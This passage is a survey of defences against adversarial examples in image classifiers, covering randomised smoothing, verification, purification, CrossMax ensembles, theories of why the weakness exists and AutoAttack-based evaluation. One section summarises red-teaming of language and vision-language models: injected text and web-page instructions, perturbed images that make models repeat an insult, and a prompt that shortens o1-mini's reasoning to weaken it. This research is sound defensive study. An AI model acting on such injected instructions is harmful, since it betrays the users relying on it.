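However large the network, adversarial training leaves open the possibility that a better attack will succeed. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee instead. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection the vote gives. Their procedure for certifying one picture is as follows:

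1. Make 100 copies, adding bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Classify them and note the most common label.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, calculate a figure p that the true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, certify the label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

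Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, on the scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from the worst classifier that would produce the same vote. A perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by its own length, and the vote falls fastest if the decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move. The share then drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, a perturbation of length 1 moves the cloud by two standard deviations, and the share falls from 99% to about 63%, which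 still wins. At length 1.16 it reaches 50%. The share cannot fall further for any other classifier with the same starting vote, so the guarantee holds however complicated the network is.

An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers only a small change to each value when an attacker alters the whole picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by the same amount produces an ℓ2 length of √3,072, or about 55.4, times that amount. The certificate therefore covers a change of 1.16/55.4, or about 5.4/255, to every value. The usual test limit is 8/255. Reaching that limit with the same noise would require the correct label on about 99.975% of noisy copies. Raising σ to 0.75 would also reach it at p = 0.99, but noisier copies are harder to classify.

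The gap is wider for larger pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, shifts each by about a third of a brightness step, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The radius also gives little protection against patches. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius of 1.16.

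Within the radius, the method assumes nothing about the attacker's knowledge, computing power or search strategy. It also works with a network of any size, because it uses only the network's outputs. The developer has to train the network on noisy images, though, because ordinary networks classify them poorly.

Certification is slow. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, it took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. Using fewer copies is faster but shrinks the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can reach about 3.8σ, but with 100 copies it can reach only about 1.5σ. Returning a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. At that setting the classifier gave no answer for 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and an attacker can cause the same failure on other pictures by altering them so that the vote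 is nearly tied.

Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger guarantee can be derived from the vote alone. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later adaptations of the method to regions of other shapes, including ones that extend further in some directions than in others. It also notes negative results.

### Proving a bound layer by layer

Verification gives a guarantee without random sampling. A program called a verifier takes a network, an input and a set of permitted changes, and tries to prove that no change in the set alters the label. It can handle an ℓ∞ budget directly.

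The usual approach is to compute the range of values each layer can produce. For example, a toy network might have one input x, which an attacker can set anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(2x) and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 0.3). ReLU, a common component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. The network gives the correct label as long as the score h₁ − h₂ is positive.

- The first unit ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from 0.5 to 0.9.
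- The lowest possible score therefore seems to be 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the proof fails.

But the score is 0.3 for every permitted x. The calculation went wrong because it combined the lowest value of h₁, which occurs at x = 0.4, with the highest value of h₂, which occurs at x = 0.6. The verifier can fix this by splitting the range of x at 0.5. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is at most 0.7, so the score is at least 0.1. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, h₁ is at least 1.0 and h₂ is at most 0.9, so the score is again at least 0.1. Together, these bounds prove that the label never changes.

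Real verifiers combine both ideas. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning program, α,β-CROWN, which bounds each layer with linear formulas instead of plain ranges. These formulas preserve some of the connections between units. Where the bounds are still too loose, the program splits the problem and bounds each part again.

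Splitting is what makes large networks so hard. A verifier often splits on whether the input to a ReLU is positive or negative, and each uncertain unit can double the number of cases. Twenty such units give up to about a million cases, and forty give up to about a trillion. Loose bounds also accumulate from layer to layer, so a deeper network tends to need more splitting. The competition's test problems give an idea of the sizes involved:

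| Network | Values in each input | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision system (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million |
| VGGNet16, for ImageNet | 150,528 | 138 million |

The verifiers could not necessarily prove much about every network in the table. In some of the VGGNet16 problems, the attacker could change only one pixel. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the vision transformers, cut them down to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. They were about 60% accurate on unaltered pictures, and the team tested them against perturbations of at most 1/255. Verification is much more practical for small control systems with a few inputs, such as the one for aircraft.

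Like smoothing, verification covers any attack within the stated set, but its guarantee holds only if the verifier is correct. The verification competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a test suite found bugs in three established verifiers.

### Cleaning or rejecting inputs

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before the input is classified. In the version that uses a diffusion model, the defender adds enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes, has the model remove the noise, and classifies the result. Wang and colleagues put the added computation at at least tens of times the classifier's own. Used alone, purification depends on the attacker being unable to compute useful gradients through the cleaning process, and Talluri reports that it collapsed once attackers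 computed them correctly. Purification can also be useful within randomised smoothing, where it cleans each noisy copy of the input before an ordinary classifier labels it, and the vote provides a certificate.

A detector is meant to identify adversarial inputs so that they can be rejected. One early method, feature squeezing, simplifies the picture, for example by reducing the number of colours, and flags the input if the classifier's output changes too much. Detection assumes that adversarial inputs differ from ordinary ones in a way that the attacker can't remove. An attacker who knows the detector can add a term for it to the loss and search for an input that fools both the detector and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017.

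In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a classifier's input and the predictions from its internal layers harder to attack. They made 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 copies of each 32 × 32 picture, added noise and small random shifts to all four versions, then enlarged the smaller ones and stacked all four into a single input. A successful perturbation therefore has to work at several scales at once. The idea came from human eyes, which constantly make small movements and see most of a scene at low resolution.

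They also noticed that an attack which makes a network call a dog a car usually leaves its middle layers with a representation closer to a dog. They therefore took a separate prediction from several layers and combined the predictions by a rule called CrossMax. An invented example with three predictions shows how it works:

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from layer A | 4 | 1 |
| Scores from layer B | 3 | 1 |
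| Scores from layer C, fooled by the attack | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

Averaging gives "car" because one extreme score outweighs the others. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from both its scores, giving (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining score in each column, which is 0 in both cases, and takes each column's median. "Dog" wins with a median of 0, against −2 for "car". The defence relies on attackers struggling to fool most of the layers at every resolution. It achieved about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) later broke it with attacks adapted to its design.

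### More computation at answering time

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, offer another way to use computation to improve robustness. Zaremba and colleagues let OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer, without training them against any attack. When an attacker inserted text to make a model answer an arithmetic problem incorrectly, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Malicious instructions on web pages also stopped working in most settings. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning also tends to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it does not require the developer to specify the attack in advance.

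Longer reasoning helped much less with perturbed pictures. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1 on pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacks' success rate as 46% at first and 39% with the most reasoning, even though they were not designed for o1. This fits the evidence that longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 from perturbed pictures, and that most of the damage happens in the vision encoder, before any reasoning starts.

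McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra computation helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input. They tested three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each picture contained an insulting sentence, and the attacker tried to make the model repeat it, using the model's parameters and a budget of 16/255. In half the tests, the prompt also told the model to ignore text in the picture. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps, and higher numbers mean the attacker is further from success.

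| Model | Adversarial training | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Vision encoder, at 2/255 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Encoder and later training, at 8/255 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. Each figure averages just two runs, but the pattern also appeared in a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5. Longer reasoning gave it little protection at first, but considerably more after McDonald and colleagues retrained its vision encoder on attacked pictures. On this evidence, added computation works best as a supplement to adversarial training, and a developer still has to choose a perturbation budget for the encoder.

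The method also assumes that the attacker can't interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But if the attacker could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

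## Why the weakness exists and whether it can be removed

How well these defences can work depends on why classifiers have the weakness. If it comes from a mistake in how developers train networks, they can correct it. If it comes from the data, from the way networks store information or from the geometry of inputs with thousands of values, it may be difficult or impossible to fix. Researchers have proposed explanations of each kind, and more than one could hold for the same network.

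### Patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. Training rewards a network for correct labels, so the network uses any pattern that predicts them, whether or not a person would notice it. Some of these patterns are reliable in ordinary pictures, but an attacker can easily reverse them.

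In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two labels, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after the attacker has made the most harmful permitted change:

average of [ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose one feature responds to ear shape and equals 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, while another responds to a faint texture and equals 0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats. An attacker who can shift either value by 0.03 can lower a dog's ear value only to 0.47, but can lower its texture value to −0.01, which indicates a cat. The texture is a useful but non-robust feature, and a network that relies on many such features will be accurate on unaltered images but not on images altered by an attacker.

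To find out whether real pictures contain features like this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on labels that looked wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original pictures.
2. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick a new class at random, such as "cat".
3. Perturb the picture slightly until the classifier calls it a cat. A person still sees a dog.
4. Label the altered picture "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
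5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and labels, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

A classifier that learned only what people can see would do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The new classifier got 63.3% right. In a harder version, a fixed rule determined each new label from the old one, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. Anything the classifier learned from the visible content would then produce wrong answers in the test, yet it still got 43.7% right.

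| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Only the perturbations connected the pictures to their new labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. Gabriel Goh, a critic, found that a little of the visible content also leaked into the random version, but this leak cannot explain the result with the fixed rule.

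This account also gives a reason why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues used one network, a ResNet-50, to build perturbed pictures, then trained five types of network on them. Attacks built on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the types that had learned most from these pictures.

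Some adversarial inputs do not fit this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new classifier could learn nothing useful from them. These attacks seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

### Whether better data would be enough

If non-robust features cause the weakness, removing them from the training data should produce a robust classifier without any attacks during training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained network. For each picture, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values as the original in the network's second-to-last layer. The rebuilt picture kept the features the robust network responds to and little else that predicts the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a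 classifier with substantial accuracy under attack. When an ordinary network guided the rebuilding, the resulting classifier had almost no accuracy under attack.

This evidence suggests that a network cannot learn from labels alone which patterns to ignore. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers must build human priors into training, meaning assumptions about what people treat as relevant. Adversarial training does this crudely, by making a pattern useless to the network if a small perturbation can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues also describe tasks where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training produces one that is accurate but not robust.

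Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned both experiments. They trained networks on pictures rebuilt in the same way, using three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden parts, and removing noise as a diffusion model does. They fitted a simple classifier to each network's output and compared its accuracy with the accuracy achieved by training the same way on the original pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, pictures with only non-robust features preserved 64.5% of the original accuracy under ordinary training with labels, but only 14.1% under the diffusion method and 7.4% under the matching method. Pictures with robust features preserved at least 67% under every method.

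Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. This limits the original claim by Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because they said only that these features help a network predict labels, which classifiers in use have to do.

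The result on robust data matters more for whether the weakness can be removed. Li and colleagues trained networks on the supposedly robust pictures and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A network trained with labels kept about 12% accuracy in one test and 4% in another, while networks trained by the matching and filling-in methods kept less than 3%. Cleaner data alone therefore gives little protection, and something about the networks must also contribute to the weakness.

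### Concepts that share the same directions

One possible cause of the weakness is the way networks store information. Each layer represents a picture as a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Studies of networks' internals suggest that a concept, such as fur or wheels, often corresponds to a direction in this space. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more than n concepts, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition. It usually does little harm, because any one picture contains few of the concepts.

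The cost is interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of concept j as

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ over other concepts i of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Here aᵢ is how strongly concept i is present, and vᵢ is its direction. The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap, and is 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated concepts. An attacker who raises each of those concepts by 0.05 adds 0.005 per concept to the reading for "cat", or 0.5 in total. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear model in the first section, with concepts in place of pixels. This overlap would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since they mix many concepts unrelated to the target.

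Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained to name the class with the most evidence in the input. They could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input, so they could exclude changes that altered the correct class. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network kept the class directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the layer was narrower, the class directions overlapped and attacks succeeded. Projected gradient descent found almost exactly the perturbation predicted from the overlaps. The similarity between the two was at least 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score 0.

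The same experiments help explain why transfer rates vary so much. When the evidence for different classes occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged their concepts differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had a strong pattern of which classes occurred together, the networks arranged their concepts almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

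Results on photographs are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would disturb the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The two-dimensional version labelled only 59% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional version, so the clearest result comes from a network too inaccurate for practical use. A narrow layer isn't always necessary, however, because weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, can also compress what a network stores into fewer dimensions. Strengthening it raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough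 to create the weakness, but they don't claim that it is always the cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they increased superposition by making each concept rarer in the data, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Networks with similar amounts of superposition sometimes differed in robustness, so the arrangement of concepts seems to matter too.

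Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they estimated it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's values from a few concepts at a time. It reconstructed adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 more accurately than the ordinary version, which suggests that their concepts overlapped less. In the last stage of the ordinary version, projected gradient descent attacks raised the average number of active concepts from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work through many concepts at once. These findings are indirect and do not show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust.

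If superposition is the main cause, the weakness could be removed in principle. Overlapping directions let a network represent as many concepts as a much larger one, so a robust network would need to be larger or to represent fewer concepts. Nobody has worked out how much computing power this would take. Bubeck and Sellke also concluded that robust networks must be large, but they argued from the difficulty of fitting data smoothly.

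### Errors in high-dimensional spaces

A more pessimistic explanation does not depend on the type of classifier. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. In 500 dimensions, a network they trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran an attack that moved points only along their own sphere, so that the correct answer could not change, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

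Gilmer and colleagues proved that this has to happen to any classifier that makes some errors. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, with p at least one half, and the sphere has n dimensions, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. To keep errors as far as possible from everything else, a classifier would have to gather them in a cap around one pole. A cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, where most points are. Any other arrangement brings the errors closer still.

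For 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10. Making errors 100,000 times rarer, or one in ten million, only raises the distance to about 0.23. With 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a common size of photograph, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.006.

Two other papers from 2018 extended the argument to more kinds of data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers inputs spread over a cube, such as the cube of all possible pictures, provided that no class is packed too densely into a small part of it. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, covers any data with concentration of measure, the property that makes the sphere argument work. In such data, even a fairly small set of points lies close to almost all the others. The paper assumes that the classifier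 has some fixed error rate before any attack. If photographs met these conditions, the only defence would be to make almost no errors.

There are good reasons to doubt that photographs have the same geometry as the spheres. Among the handwritten digits of MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a set containing 1% of the digits that lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a network with about the same accuracy to be roughly five times as robust. Adversarial training had already made networks for these digits more robust without reducing their ordinary errors, whereas on the spheres robustness could not improve unless ordinary errors fell.

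The weakness can be removed even in the spheres task, because the theorem restricts only classifiers that make errors, and a classifier for this task need not make any. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose design suited the task, on an unlimited supply of points, and it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. When they trained it on only a million points, they estimated its error rate at less than one in ten billion, but attacks still worked. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that, after a modest amount of training, makes almost no errors on ordinary or attacked points from the spheres.

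The assumptions also look wrong for images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that realistic classes of images violate them by being concentrated in small regions, but it still found that larger images were easier to attack. On one dataset, raising the resolution from 64 to 400 cut the average squared change per pixel needed for an untargeted attack to about a fifteenth. The experiment does not show whether the cause is geometry, the structure of the images or some property of neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, judges that the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical attacks by itself.

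*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers an account that depends less on errors. Real pictures occupy a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pictures. Training teaches a network how to classify points on this surface, but not points slightly off it. Because the surface has so few dimensions, a great many directions lead off it, and an attacker needs only one in which the network's answer is wrong. On this view, a defender could repair the weakness by training on enough points around the surface, though the paper proves that adversarial training does this inefficiently. The account can't be complete, because the attack on the spheres stayed on the surface the data came from.

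### What human vision suggests

Human vision is an obvious objection to any claim that the weakness is inevitable. People also take in a very large number of values through their eyes and make mistakes, but the perturbations that fool networks rarely change what people see. A theorem that covers every classifier should cover people too, so either its assumptions fail for real scenes or equally small changes that nobody has found would fool people.

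The second possibility is harder to exclude than it seems. Experimenters can try only transfer attacks on people, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system. Transfer attacks make networks look more robust than they are, and they may do the same for people.

Experiments of this kind have found small effects. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues built perturbations against several networks at once and showed people the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations made people more likely to choose the attacker's label out of two. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked. They showed two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example,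 which looked more like a cat, even if neither contained one. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

These experiments measured a slight bias in people's forced choices. The perturbations did not make people mistake a clear picture of one thing for another, as they do with networks. But the results suggest that people respond weakly to some of the patterns networks depend on, so robust and non-robust features may differ only in degree. Larger perturbations can more clearly change what people see, which is one reason Bartoldson and colleagues predict a ceiling on robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget.

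### How much of the space a network assigns to one class

A recent explanation puts this difference between people and networks at the centre. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs that it assigns to that class with high confidence:

{ x in [0,1]ᴰ : P(class | x) > 0.9 }

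D is the number of values in a picture, each between 0 and 1. The set for "cat" contains photographs of cats, but also a huge number of pictures that look like random noise.

To explore the set, they start from random noise, follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the class, and stop when confidence passes 90%. They repeat this many times and measure how widely the resulting pictures vary, using the participation ratio:

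(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the pictures along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 10 if the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and it is D if they vary equally in all D directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For photographs of any one class, it was about 10, and another way of estimating dimension gave about 20. On ImageNet, the ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network, compared with about 20 for photographs. Results were similar for CLIP, whose encoder many vision-language models share, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

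Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which extends in almost every direction must pass close to almost every picture, so an attacker never has far to go. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the space of pictures. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

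where R is a kind of average radius. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, so each missing direction adds 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains if the picture lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions where it does extend. With D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for full ones.

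The toy model explains the trend better than it explains real attacks. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the usual limit of 8/255 moves the input a squared distance of only about 3. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is much farther away than that, at an average squared distance of 50.

Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to more than 70%. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its sets and the further they lay from a random starting picture. The most robust networks' sets still had a dimension of about 250, far above that of photographs. For a few of these networks' classes, with dimensions around 80 to 140, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs or deer. Nearly all the other pictures looked like noise.

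There are several reasons not to read this correlation as causal. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension of their sets. Adversarial training, which produced most of the robust networks, could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. The measurement method also links dimension to robustness. The search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as it enters the set. If the set is close by, the final pictures are still mostly the original noise, so they have a high participation ratio. A high dimension could therefore be a sign that the set is near rather than the reason it is near.

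The comparison with people is also less exact than it appears, because the figures of 10 to 20 describe only ordinary photographs. People also confidently recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with a little noise of any sort added, and those images vary in many more directions. The gap between networks and people is probably real, since people do not see cats in random noise, but its size is unknown.

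The explanation would still be good news for defenders if it held up. Developers cannot reduce the number of values in a photograph without losing detail, but training evidently can reduce the dimension of a network's sets. Salvatore and colleagues consider this reduction necessary for solving the problem but have not shown that it would be enough.

### Whether models that resemble human vision are more robust

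If a mismatch with human vision causes the weakness, models that see more like people should resist attacks better. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 144 image models. They took scores from Brain-Score, whose tests compare a model's internal values with recordings from the visual areas of primates' brains, compare its answers and mistakes with people's, or measure its accuracy on difficult pictures. The researchers then ran AutoAttack on each model with small budgets, up to 1/255, because many models would have failed completely at larger ones.

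| Average score | Variation in robust accuracy explained at 0.25/255 | At 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to people's behaviour | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on difficult pictures | 19.4% | 2.3% |

General resemblance to human vision is therefore a very weak predictor of robustness. Some individual tests predicted it better. At the largest budget, the more robust models tended to classify objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted, as people do. Their responses to textures were also more like those of one visual area of the brain. But Hoak and colleagues compared 105 tests with three budgets, which makes 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% test for significance by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern because the results consistently involve shape and texture.

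The robust models also scored similarly to one another, while the other models' scores varied widely. Hoak and colleagues take this as a sign that particular kinds of resemblance lead to robustness. But their collection included adversarially trained models, so the training could explain both the similar scores and the robustness. To find out, developers would have to train models towards human-like use of shape without using any attacked pictures.

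### What would decide between the explanations

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing networks that differ in many ways at once. Experiments that change only one proposed cause would be more informative. To test superposition, researchers could push a large image network's concepts towards right angles while keeping its training data and clean accuracy the same. To test the account that Salvatore and colleagues give, they could penalise a network during training for confidently labelling noise, and measure the dimension in a way that does not depend on how far the search has to travel. In both experiments, the network must learn only from unaltered photographs, and the researchers must design attacks specifically for it, because many defences have looked strong until someone attacked them this way.

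Non-robust features and superposition are competing explanations for the result of the experiment with wrong-looking labels. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the new classifier's success to patterns in the data, while Gorton and Lewis think the perturbations carry overlapping combinations of concepts that the first network had learned. Repeating the experiment with a first network that has very little superposition could help to separate the two explanations. If small perturbations still fooled the first network, and a new classifier trained on them still learned to recognise ordinary cats, the patterns would have to be in the data. If small perturbations no longer fooled the first network, superposition would be the better explanation.

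The geometric explanation, by contrast, implies that robustness can't improve much unless ordinary errors become far rarer. Researchers could check this for photographs, as Gilmer and colleagues did for digits, by looking for a set that contains 1% of the pictures and lies far from the rest. A network that resisted perturbations as well as people do, while still making ordinary mistakes, would show more directly that geometry does not prevent a repair. It might not show which of the other explanations was right, because adversarial training changes a network's features, its superposition and the dimension of its sets all at once.

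## How much robustness has been achieved and at what cost

Researchers can measure how well a defence works without knowing what causes the weakness. Most test on CIFAR-10 pictures and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. An ordinary network gets every picture wrong under these attacks. A network Mądry's group trained in 2017 gets 44% right, and the best one in the public rankings gets 75% right. Almost all of that gain comes from adversarial training, which lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

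### How researchers score a defence

Researchers used to choose and tune the attacks that tested their own defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a common test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model, and a model gets credit for a picture only if it labels the picture correctly under all four.

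- Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps twice as large as the budget, halve them when the loss stops rising fast enough, and continue from the most damaging picture found so far.
- FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack queries the model up to 5,000 times per picture and uses no gradients.

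The variety matters because a defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without making the model any harder to fool, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat scores of 9 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 3 for "deer", so that it is 95% confident in "cat". Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no label. But the confidence is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

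−(score of correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the cat this is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5, with or without the multiplication. They compared attacks on 43 defended models. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best standard version of projected gradient descent with the usual loss, and 48.5% under their own version with the new loss. The models were the same, so about six points of the apparent robustness came from using a weaker attack.

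Running four attacks on each of more than 50 models from 35 papers gave lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, it was more than 10 points lower.

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A model's score can only fall as attacks improve. Mądry's group measured 46% for its own network, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04%. Four published defences in an early version of the ranking scored between 0% and 1.35%, although each labelled about 90% of unaltered pictures correctly.

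Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. In *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, the organisers restrict the kinds of model they accept and invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular defences. Without these measures, designers could tune a defence to withstand AutoAttack but few other attacks.

### Present scores and the accuracy they cost

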